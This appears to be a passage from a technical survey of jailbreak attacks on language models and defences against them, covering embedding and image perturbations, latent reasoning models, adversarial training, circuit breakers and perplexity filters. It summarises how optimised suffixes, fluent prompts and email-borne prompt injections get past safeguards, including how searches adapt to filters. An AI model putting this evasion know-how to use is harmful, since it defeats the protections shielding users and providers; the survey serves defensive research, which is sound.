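On 2,000 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the moderation tool flagged between 17 and 218 answers from each of four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, before the search and none after it. For the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, the number fell from 278 to 59. The same tool guided the search and judged the final answers. Because the search continues until the tool no longer flags an answer, a different tool might still find harmful answers. Saglam and Kalogerias also limited answers to 128 tokens, which could hide harm that appears later.

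In every case, each altered vector was still closest to its original token. A two-dimensional example shows how such a change can still affect the model's response. Suppose "tea" is at (0, 0), "coffee" is at (4, 0) and "milk" is at (0, 4). "Tea" is the nearest word to any point whose coordinates are both below 2. If the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a program that converts vectors to their nearest words will therefore print the same prompt. Suppose also that the model adds the first coordinate to twice the second and refuses if the total is more than 2. The original input gives 0 and the altered one gives 3, so the model now refuses a prompt that looks identical.

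Real models have only around 100,000 tokens, and their token vectors have over a thousand dimensions, so the space around each token is huge compared with the changes to its vector. A 50-token prompt also has 50 vectors to adjust.

Saglam and Kalogerias tried to reverse the method to make answers more harmful, but failed. They suggest that safety training surrounds ordinary prompts with a broad region where the model refuses, so small random changes rarely produce a harmful answer that could guide the search. Schwinn and colleagues had near-total success, but they used the model's own gradients and put no limit on how far the vectors could move, so the two results are compatible. The failure also doesn't show that vectors which still decode to the original words are safe. A gradient search confined to such vectors would be a better test.

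### Who can supply such vectors

People who run an open model can insert vectors without a provider filtering them, while customers of a text-only service can't insert any. Services that accept images give users some indirect control over the vectors. A network called an encoder turns each picture into vectors and feeds them into the language model alongside the token embeddings. Small changes to the pixels produce small changes in these vectors, which aren't limited to the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary.

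Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such changes on open models in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*. (This is Shaolong Chen, not Haokun Chen of the TOFU experiment.) They altered each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 255, which people can hardly notice. This cut Qwen2.5-VL 7B's accuracy on questions about details in pictures from 42.0% to 8.7%.

The altered images sometimes worked on other models. Images optimised for a model called SkiLa reduced the accuracy of another model, Monet, to 0% on one set of questions that it had answered correctly, but left it at 97.4% on a second set. Both models derive from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, so transfer to an unrelated system would probably be harder.

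A user of a closed service can upload such an image but can't get the gradients needed to optimise it for that service. The service may also resize or compress the picture, and the encoder limits which vectors any picture can produce. The experiments show that control over pixels can give a lot of control over the output, but they covered no closed systems and measured wrong answers rather than lost refusals. The same method could in principle work through audio encoders, but the study did not include audio.

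### Models that feed their own vectors back

Latent reasoning models take in vectors without tokens as a normal part of their work. An ordinary reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back as text. A latent reasoning model skips the writing and uses its internal vector from one step as input to the next:

h_i = f(question, h_1 … h_(i−1))

After a fixed or variable number of steps, often around ten, the model writes an answer based on the question and all the vectors. This takes much less compute than writing thousands of tokens.

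A latent reasoning model's own vectors are unlike text, but the model trained with them. Glitch tokens come from real strings, but the model hardly ever saw them in training. The vectors that Schwinn and colleagues optimised are probably unlike both text and anything the model saw in training. If safety training fails because an input is unfamiliar to the model, a latent reasoning model's own vectors should pose no special problem. Their familiarity to the model doesn't help a monitor that reads text, though.

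Chen and colleagues compared five text-based latent reasoning models with two small models that reason in words. They put five optimised tokens before school maths problems from GSM8K, without changing the correct answers.

| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with optimised tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Words | 40.7% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Words | 77.3% | 61.4% |
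| CODI | Vectors | 56.0% | 3.9% |
| SIM-CoT | Vectors | 42.7% | 0.9% |
| PCCoT | Vectors | 48.3% | 1.1% |
| CoLaR | Vectors | 27.3% | 0.2% |
| RoT | Vectors | 24.3% | 4.2% |

CODI was built from this Llama model and CoLaR from the DeepSeek one, so different base models don't fully explain the gap. Part of it may arise because the search is easier when only a few smooth steps separate the question from the answer. But the latent models also lost more accuracy in a test that used no gradients, in which Chen and colleagues put irrelevant sentences containing numbers before the problems.

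CODI seems particularly vulnerable to numbers, which appeared in 70% of its optimised prefixes and in under 1% of those for Llama. When Chen and colleagues barred numbers from three-token prefixes, CODI kept 26.0% accuracy instead of 7.8%. The results may therefore reflect compressed arithmetic as much as reasoning in vectors, and they don't cover refusals.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the vectors matter by swapping them between normal and altered versions of the same problem. CoLaR's accuracy on normal problems fell from 27.3% to 1.0% with vectors from the altered ones. The reverse swap brought its accuracy on altered problems back up to 25.3%, so its vectors do carry the reasoning. The first swap hardly affected RoT. An image model called LVR scored 72.0% on one test even when zeros replaced its vectors, so its apparent reasoning contributed nothing there.

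When a model reasons in words, a reader can check the steps and may notice a stray number entering the calculation. With CoLaR, the reader sees only the question and the final answer, not the reasoning where the error occurred. Decoding the reasoning vectors into words recovers some of it. In the examples Chen and colleagues examined, tokens from the misleading prefix sometimes appeared among the decoded words. But Saglam and Kalogerias changed models' answers without changing any decoded words, so normal-looking decoded text doesn't rule out a change that affects the answer.

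## Safety training on altered embeddings

In continuous adversarial training, a developer searches for harmful input vectors during safety training and teaches the model to refuse them. This makes models much more resistant to adversarial suffixes, even though no text produces the vectors used in training. It helps far less against fluent rewordings of a harmful request, and it makes models refuse harmless requests more often.

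### The inner search and the outer update

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) described the method that most later work builds on. Each safety example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." Training alternates between two steps.

The first step is the inner search. It looks for the small change δ to the request's embeddings that makes the harmful answer most probable:

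δ\* = the δ that maximises log P_θ(ŷ | E(x) + δ), with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every token i

Here E(x) is the sequence of embeddings for the request, δ_i is the change to the i-th embedding, and θ is the set of model parameters, which stay fixed during the search. The radius ε limits how far each embedding can move. Xhonneux and colleagues set it to a fraction of the average length of the model's embeddings.

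The second step, the outer update, changes the parameters to reduce

loss(θ) = −log P_θ(y | E(x) + δ\*) + log P_θ(ŷ | E(x) + δ\*) − log P_θ(y_u | x_u)

averaged over the training examples. The first term makes the refusal more probable on the altered request, and the second makes the harmful answer less probable. The third protects usefulness: x_u is an ordinary request and y_u is a good answer to it. Without this term, a model could do very well by refusing everything. The search then starts again on the updated model.

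If the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 on the altered request and the harmful answer 0.5, the first two terms add up to 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.1, the sum falls to 0.51 − 2.30 = −1.79. The second term has no lower limit, because the logarithm keeps falling as the harmful answer becomes less probable. This term tended to dominate training in early experiments, and models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore nearly switched off each of the first two terms once it passed a set value.

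### Why vectors are cheaper than tokens

During training, the earlier method R2D2 searched for adversarial suffixes made of real tokens. Testing many candidate tokens took 2,570 forward or backward passes through the model for each altered example. Continuous adversarial training searches over vectors by following the gradient, which takes only 20 passes per example. Over the whole training, R2D2 took 166 million passes and continuous adversarial training took 234,000. The difference is partly because R2D2 also trained on more examples.

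Training with an inner search still takes much more computation than ordinary training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an eight-step search takes about two thirds of the computation in a closely related method. Its own method runs the search on a smaller copy of the model and updates far fewer parameters, which cut computation per step by 29.6% but made the model somewhat less robust. The experiments covered classifiers, not chat models.

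### What the first version achieved

On 40 harmful requests, continuous adversarial training reduced the success of optimised suffixes from 87.5% to 17.5% for Mistral 7B and from 42.5% to 5% for Llama 2 7B. The altered embeddings seem essential. Suffix success fell by 2.5 percentage points when Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on the same data without altering the embeddings, and by 62.5 points when they altered them using a one-step search.

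Models that resisted altered embeddings better also resisted suffixes better, with a reported correlation of 0.99. This result is not conclusive, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 fits a sample of only four models.

When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the radius, the vector search still broke every model they had trained, so the method does little to protect a model whose users can insert their own vectors. It also left Mistral vulnerable to readable prompts that another language model wrote and refined, whose success rate fell only from 90% to 77.5%.

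The training also made some models refuse harmless requests. Phi-3 Mini answered 39 of 40 harmless requests before training and 26 afterwards. It answered 36 after a variant of the training that penalises drift from the original model instead of using ordinary conversations. The model trained with R2D2 answered 17. It refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse commands.

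### Two relatives that work inside the model

Latent adversarial training uses the same two steps but alters the activations inside the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) altered both the embeddings and the activations at four layers. For Llama 3 8B, the success rate of suffix attacks fell from 19.7% to 0.9%. Refusal training on the same data without alterations lowered it to 3.9%, so the alterations contributed less here than in the Gemma experiment. They mattered more for readable prompts refined by another model, which succeeded 14.3% of the time after plain refusal training and 3.3% after the full method. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

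*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) criticises such methods for relying on a narrow set of harmful answers as targets, which exposes the model to much the same failure repeatedly. The paper proposes a search that needs no target answer.

Circuit breakers avoid the search altogether. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that many different prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but the model has to pass through similar internal states to write it. They trained the model to make those states unusable:

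loss = c₁ · max(0, cos(a_old, a_new)) on harmful text + c₂ · ‖a_old − a_new‖ on ordinary text

Here a_old is the original model's activation, a_new is the retrained model's, and cos measures how closely their directions agree. If a harmful passage used to produce the activation (3, 0) and now produces (0, 3), the cosine is zero and the first term adds nothing to the loss. The second term penalizes changes to activations on ordinary text. During training, the weights c₁ and c₂ shift emphasis from the first term towards the second.

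In Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers reduced the average rate of harmful answers across nine attacks and a test with no attack from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of chat quality. The success rate of the one attack that used optimised vectors fell from 80.4% to 9.6%. Weeks later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised that attack's success rate to 100% with a stronger search.

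### Why training on vectors should help against text

An adversarial suffix adds new tokens to a request, while the inner search only slightly changes the embeddings of tokens already there. It is not obvious why training against these changes should help a model resist suffixes. Fu and Wang (2026) studied this question in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, using a model simple enough to prove results about.

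The model is a single attention step without the exponential function that normally sets the attention weights. Its prompt contains N examples, each a list of numbers x_i with an answer y_i = w · x_i, followed by a new x without an answer. The model has to predict the missing answer, and w is not given in the prompt. An embedding matrix W turns each x_i into W x_i before the attention step.

During training, an adversary may shift each example's embedding by up to ε. In the test, an adversary instead shifts the raw numbers in the last M examples by up to ρ, which stands in for a suffix. Fu and Wang proved that

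test error ≤ C · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σ_i σ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C′

where C and C′ are constants. The σ_i are the singular values of W, which are the factors by which it stretches space in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them.

A larger training radius lowers this bound. If W has two singular values of 1, the fraction is 2 for a radius of zero, 1 for a radius of 1 and 0.12 for a radius of 2. Intuitively, W turns every change in the raw numbers into some change in the embeddings, so a model trained against all embedding changes up to a certain size is also trained against the raw changes that cause them.

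The bound also favours a matrix that stretches space evenly. With a radius of 1, singular values of 2 and 0.5 give a fraction of 15.1, while two values of 1.25 give 1.4.

The theory makes the transfer from vectors to text plausible, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is that text changes in discrete steps. An attacker in the simple model can change the raw input by any small amount, whereas the change from replacing one token with another in real text may fall outside the training radius. The proof also concerns a simplified training objective, chosen because it has an exact solution.

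A lower bound also does not mean a better model. According to Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model's predictions, if W stays fixed and ε keeps growing, every prediction shrinks towards zero, regardless of the examples. No attack can change such a model's answer, but the answer is useless, like that of a chatbot that refuses everything.

Fu and Wang then tested a practical consequence on six real models by adding a penalty for uneven singular values to continuous adversarial training. The table shows the success of optimised suffixes and, as a measure of usefulness, how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

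| Model | Suffix success: original | Standard | With penalty | Preferred: original | Standard | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
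| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Standard continuous adversarial training reduced the success rate of adversarial suffixes in all six models, but it also made answers much worse. Mistral's answers won 91% of comparisons before the training and lost most of them afterward.

The penalty's effect is less clear. Vicuna was much more useful with it, and Llama 3.1 was much less useful. Fu and Wang gave the safety terms a weight of 0.1 in the runs with the penalty and 0.5 in the standard runs. That difference alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful with the penalty. Varying the penalty's strength produced no consistent trend. They used the same radius in every run, so the experiments did not test the bound's main prediction.

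### Resisting strange strings but not plain rewordings

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) gave more weight during training to the altered requests that the model handled worst, meaning those with a high loss. For Mistral 7B, this cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 10.0% to 5.6%. For Llama 3 8B, one version of the method cut the rate to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of harmless requests. Reweighting also can't add kinds of request that are missing from the training data.

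Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that the main problem is requests missing from the training data. They distinguish two kinds of harmful prompt. A model-specific prompt draws a harmful answer from a particular model, though such an answer would rarely follow it in natural text. Most optimised suffixes are of this kind, and they usually fail on other models. A data-specific prompt is ordinary language that a harmful answer could naturally follow. Such prompts tend to work on many models because different models learn from much the same text.

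Continuous adversarial training searches for weaknesses specific to the model by altering the embeddings of each training request, but it uses a short, fixed list of requests. A model trained this way may therefore resist an elaborate optimised string but still answer the same request after a simple rewording or translation.

To close this gap, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, not just continue it. Given a harmful answer, the model can generate many prompts that might have led to it. The researchers kept 1,600 of the most effective prompts and ran continuous adversarial training on them, a combination they call Distributional Adversarial Training.

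The next table shows how many of 100 harmful requests were answered under each kind of attack, along with two measures of usefulness. "Any attack" also includes repeated plain requests and prompts refined by another model. XSTest checks for exaggerated refusals, and higher scores are better. MixAT is an earlier method that trains on optimised tokens as well as altered embeddings.

| Model and training | Optimised suffix | Randomly garbled request | Fluent diffusion prompt | Any attack | XSTest | MMLU |
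|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Continuous | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Latent | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% | 63.6% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Diffusion prompts, embeddings unaltered | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| Distributional | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
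| Qwen 2.5 14B, original | 92% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| Continuous | 9% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| MixAT | 5% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Distributional | 5% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

For Llama, continuous adversarial training stopped every garbled-text attack but hardly any attacks with fluent prompts. Training on the diffusion prompts without altering their embeddings stopped most of the fluent prompts but few of the garbled ones. Robustness to unnatural text is therefore largely separate from robustness to natural text, and a developer who tests only one can badly misjudge the other.

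Combining the two kinds of training reduced the "any attack" success rate to 36% for Llama and 18% for Qwen, compared with 77% and 75% for MixAT, the next best method. Knowledge scores barely changed, but XSTest scores fell by about 20 points for Llama and 28 for Qwen. Llama's score fell just as much with plain continuous adversarial training, while Qwen's fell less. The circuit-breaker model's high XSTest score isn't comparable, because its training data included that test.

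The same method produced the fluent prompts used in training and in the test, though the harmful requests came from different collections. Only the models trained on diffusion prompts had been trained on this style, which may explain part of their advantage. Without the fluent-prompt column, continuous and distributional training look about equally good for Llama. The rates are cumulative, so a typical rewording succeeds less often than the listed rate.

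Both the number and the choice of training prompts mattered. In a further test on Llama, training on 16 diffusion prompts per harmful behaviour instead of one cut the success rate of new diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues used the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, 61% of the attacks succeeded, more than after training on a single effective prompt.

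They also offer a guarantee. If the loss never exceeds M in size, then

| true risk − risk on diffusion prompts | ≤ 2Mτ

where τ measures how much the diffusion model's prompts differ from the ones people would really write before a harmful answer. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two have nothing in common. Hu and colleagues assume that τ is small but do not measure it, and at τ = 1 the bound says nothing. It also assumes training on everything the diffusion model suggests, whereas they kept only the most effective prompts.

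### Why finite training leaves gaps

Some researchers argue that gaps are inevitable, whatever the training method. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, split each prompt into a concept, such as baking a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. Their argument needs three main assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible. The query only changes how probable each one is.
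- Safety training makes harmful answers less probable but never impossible.
- By changing the query, an attacker can shift the answer probabilities by some distance s towards harm.

A model counts as broken if its harmful answers together reach a small set probability. Su and colleagues then prove that an attacker succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − γ · (1 − Φ(a + s√(n − 1)))

Here n is the number of possible answers, a is larger when more of them are harmful, and Φ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows. Harmful answers to a harmful request can take countless forms, while developers write relatively few safe ones, so Su and colleagues expect Φ to be close to 1. The factor γ measures how tightly safety training concentrates models in the safest region, compared with an even spread over all possible behaviour.

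The theorem is titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but whether jailbreaks are unavoidable depends on γ. If Φ is 0.999, an attacker is guaranteed to succeed at least 99% of the time when γ is 10, but the guaranteed rate is zero when γ is 1,000. Safety training tries to concentrate a model on safe behaviour, and nobody has measured γ for a real model. The third assumption also assumes the attacker already has much of what the theorem is meant to establish. The result is better read as a description of what safety training would have to achieve than as a proof that it must fail.

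The second assumption is at least realistic for training that rewards a fixed refusal. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, even if it has never learned to recover once it has begun an unsafe answer. The paper proposes training models to correct their own unsafe continuations.

A simpler argument concerns rare failures. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) notes that seeing a failure with probability p takes more than about 1/p independent samples. The chance that m samples all miss it is

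(1 − p)^m

A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per sample has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million samples and a 5% chance of never appearing in three million. The paper also argues that no finite amount of data can guarantee safety if safe models had zero probability before training, but this condition assumes most of the conclusion.

The sampling argument applies to developers who wait for failures to turn up by chance. Adversarial training searches for failures, so it can find in a few steps what random testing would miss, but only where it searches. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training that searched around a fixed list of requests left Llama vulnerable to 88% of the attacks that used fluent prompts.

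## Filters that look for improbable text

Since training leaves gaps, a provider can also screen prompts before the model answers them. A perplexity filter blocks or sets aside any text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. It catches most unreadable optimised strings, but it misses attacks in fluent language and flags some ordinary requests. Other defences damage the prompt, because optimised strings tend to stop working when they are changed.

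### How the filter works

The filter flags a text if its perplexity exceeds a chosen threshold. The chat model can compute the perplexity, which adds very little computation because the model already calculates the necessary token probabilities when it processes a prompt.

A long prompt can hide a short nonsense string. In an invented example, the model gives each token of an ordinary request a probability of 0.1 and each token of a nonsense string a probability of 0.0001, and the threshold is 50. If a ten-token nonsense string follows a 20-token request, the perplexity of the whole prompt is

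(0.1^20 × 0.0001^10)^(−1/30) = 10^(60/30) = 100

and the filter flags it. If the request has 190 tokens, perhaps because the user pasted in a letter, the same string gives

(0.1^190 × 0.0001^10)^(−1/200) = 10^(230/200) ≈ 14

This is barely above 10, the perplexity of the request alone, so the filter misses the string.

A windowed filter splits a text into short chunks and flags the whole text if any chunk is too improbable. With chunks of ten tokens, the last chunk of the long prompt is exactly the nonsense string and has a perplexity of 10,000. If a boundary fell in the middle of the string, a chunk with five nonsense tokens and five ordinary ones would still have a perplexity of about 316. With chunks of 100 tokens, 90 ordinary tokens would again dilute the string, and the chunk's perplexity would be only about 20.

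Short chunks also make false alarms more likely. Suppose the 200-token prompt ends in a web link instead, and each of the link's ten tokens has a probability of 0.001. The link raises the perplexity of the whole prompt only to about 13, but a chunk containing only the link has a perplexity of 1,000.

Dilution affects documents as well as prompts. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) examines texts that attackers plant for a model to retrieve. Scoring whole texts was ineffective, so the paper's method splits each text in two and compares the halves.

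### The first tests, in 2023

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of filter on suffixes from the search that Zou and colleagues had just published. They used five open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They set each filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request without a suffix. The windowed filter, with chunks of ten tokens, caught every optimised string. The plain filter missed 1% of them on ChatGLM and none on the other models.

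They also ran the filters on ordinary instructions. The table shows how many of these each filter wrongly flagged.

| Scoring model | Plain filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues' choice of threshold probably explains some of these false alarms. The harmful requests are mostly short commands in plain English, while ordinary instructions vary much more. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer ordinary instructions, possibly without missing many of the suffixes.

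Jain and colleagues concluded that turning away about one in ten harmless requests would be unacceptable for any service. The problem is worse because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a filter with a false positive rate (the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags) of 8.9% raises about 89 false alarms for each attack it catches. At a rate of 1%, it would still raise about ten. Jain and colleagues therefore suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need other defences, or to help identify malicious users.

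### Why ordinary text sets it off

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and much useful text is unpredictable. In a Google DeepMind report, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) name code, links and mathematics as likely sources of false alarms. A link may contain a random identifier that no model could guess. If a tokenizer groups digits in threes, a model can do no better than give each group in a random account number a probability of about 0.001, which means a perplexity of about 1,000. Code is often repetitive, but programmers choose the names in it freely. In mathematics, many symbols or numbers could reasonably come next.

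Models predict text in less common languages less well because they have seen less of it. Tokenizers also cut words in these languages into more pieces. This doesn't always raise perplexity, since the later pieces of a word are often easy to guess, but it makes the scores less reliable. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) gives this as the reason two detectors of machine-written text, which also rely on token probabilities, largely failed on scripts such as Chinese, Arabic and Greek. A filter with a single threshold for all languages may therefore block speakers of some languages far more often than others. A provider could set separate thresholds for each language and for code, but many prompts mix them.

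*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter that takes less compute because it needs only a tokenizer. The filter counts characters per token, because encoded or encrypted text splits into more, shorter tokens than the same text in plain form. It would presumably also need adjusting for languages whose words the tokenizer splits into small pieces.

### Google's tests on Gemini

Shi and colleagues tested the filter against prompt injection. They hid instructions in emails and calendar entries to make Gemini send a user's private data, such as a passport number, to an attacker. One automated search, Beam Search, added unreadable strings of tokens to the instructions. Two others, Actor Critic and TAP, wrote instructions in natural language.

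The filter caught 75% and 69% of the unreadable strings on two versions of Gemini 1.5, with a false positive rate of 1%, but it caught none of the readable instructions. Using chunks of 20 tokens raised detection of the unreadable strings to about 90%.

The filter looked much weaker on Gemini 2.0, where Shi and colleagues reported how often the best string from each search succeeded. The last column shows the results when the searches ran against Gemini with the filter in place.

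| Search | No filter | Filter | Filter, search adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (unreadable) | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP (readable) | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

A filter can catch most strings of a certain kind and still miss the one that works best, which helps reconcile the results for the two generations of Gemini. An attacker needs only one string that gets through, so the detection rate for individual strings overstates how much protection the filter provides.

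Adapting the search to the filter made two of the three attacks less successful. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defence can make the search harder without protecting the model from strings found in other ways, so the lower figures in the last column are not good evidence that the filter resists informed attackers.

### Fluent attacks

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested the perplexity filter on attacks written in fluent text. The study collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, many of them wrapping a harmful request in a role-play or hypothetical scenario. It tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and applied five thresholds. The filter flagged none of the resulting 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful attacks.

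These 3,000 records come from only 100 different prompts. If none of 100 prompts triggers a filter, the true rate for similar prompts could still be as high as about 3%. The successful attacks were also concentrated in a few models. Going by the rates for each model, 260 of the 346 came from Granite 4.1, while no attack in this test succeeded against OLMo 3.1 or Qwen 3.6. Even so, the main conclusion is unsurprising, because the prompts were about as predictable as ordinary text, or more so, and no threshold can separate texts with the same scores.

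Optimised strings can also look ordinary. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, report that searches which also reward fluency weaken both the plain and the windowed filter. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, tested a perplexity filter on three open models trained to avoid the word "purple". They counted any output containing the word as unsafe, to make failures unambiguous. The filter stopped every ordinary adversarial suffix but only 0–24% of attacks by someone who knew about it.

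This overturned a 2023 result from Jain and colleagues, who had found that their search could not keep perplexity low and still overcome refusals. They suggested that filters might work better for text than they had for images, but warned that better searches might change this.

### Adding up small signs

Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a harder test for the filters by matching 1,012 attacks, most of them from searches that reward fluency, with 1,012 harmless prompts of similar perplexity. They measured how often a random attack scored higher than a random harmless prompt, where 50% is chance. Across six open models, the plain filter reached only 46–51%, which the matching nearly guarantees. The best windowed filter for each model reached 77–91%, so even fairly fluent attacks often contain a few odd stretches.

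The best chunk length was between 1 and 15 tokens, depending on the model, and chunks of 20 did consistently worse. Since 20 had worked best on Google's emails, a provider would need to tune the length on its own traffic.

Their own detector looks for a lasting change instead of a single odd chunk. At each token, it measures the model's uncertainty about the next token and compares this with the model's typical uncertainty while reading the service's fixed instructions. If Z_t is the difference at token t, in standardised units, the running total is

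W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + Z_t)

and the detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. For example, differences of 0.5, −1 and 0.2 in an ordinary request give totals of 0.5, 0 and 0.2. If a suffix follows with differences of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.8, the total rises to 1.7, 2.9 and then 4.7. With a threshold of 4, the detector catches the suffix at its third token, although no single difference comes close to 4.

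By the same measure, this detector beat the best windowed filter on four of the six models, tied on one and did slightly worse on one. On LLaMA-2 7B, about a fifth of the prompts it flagged were harmless. Half of all prompts in that test were attacks, so harmless prompts would make up a much larger share of those flagged in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer. The running total seems to matter more than the choice of signal, since on the same model it worked even better with the improbability of each token than with the model's uncertainty.

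### Random character changes

Some defences try to break an optimised string without first detecting it. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in an optimised suffix could reduce its success rate to below 1% on Vicuna and Llama 2. A provider doesn't know which part of a prompt is a suffix, or whether there is one, so their method makes several copies of the prompt and changes random characters throughout each. The model answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are harmful, and the user receives an answer that agrees with the majority verdict.

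If each copy has an independent chance α of leading to a safe answer, the chance that most of N copies do so, for an odd N, is

Σ_(t > N/2) C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t)

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies and an α of 0.8, this comes to 94%. With an α of 0.4, it is only 32%, which is worse than answering a single altered copy. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, whether it is safe or harmful.

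Robey and colleagues turned this formula into a guarantee by assuming that a suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this assumption rarely holds in practice, because the attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change. In one of their tests on Llama 2, the curve they fitted still gave a success rate of 9.7% after ten changes and levelled off at about 4%. Their revised guarantee allows for a small remaining success rate, but someone has to measure it for each model and type of attack.

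The method also has drawbacks for ordinary users. The model has to produce ten answers for ten copies, and the random changes can garble a harmless request. According to *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), the changes can be so severe that the model no longer understands the request. That paper proposes rewriting each copy without changing its meaning, for example by summarising or translating it.

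Neither random character changes nor rewriting protected models from the fluent attacks in the 2026 audit. The attacks' average success rate was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with character changes and 16.0% with rewriting. These attacks depend on the prompt's meaning, which survives a few typos and which rewriting is meant to preserve.

The largest increase in 30 comparisons was for Phi-4, whose success rate rose from 24% to 38% with random character changes. Pratap and colleagues suggest that noise makes a request look less like the text on which the model learned to refuse. "Mismatched generalization" would predict this, but the evidence is weak, because one result with a p-value of about 0.03 could easily occur by chance in 30 comparisons. Gemma 4's success rate also rose from 0% to 5% in the perplexity test, although the filter never fired and couldn't have changed the prompts, so differences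 of a few points mean little in this audit.

### Paraphrasing and splitting tokens again

Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the model, which usually removed the suffix that suppressed refusals. The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5% for Vicuna and from 96% to 33% for Guanaco, close to the rates for harmful requests with no suffix. Paraphrasing barely helped a third model, Alpaca, because it answered 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix.

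The quality of answers to ordinary instructions fell by about 10–15%. ChatGPT sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it, which may account for part of the loss. It also sometimes refused to reword a harmful request, which adds some protection.

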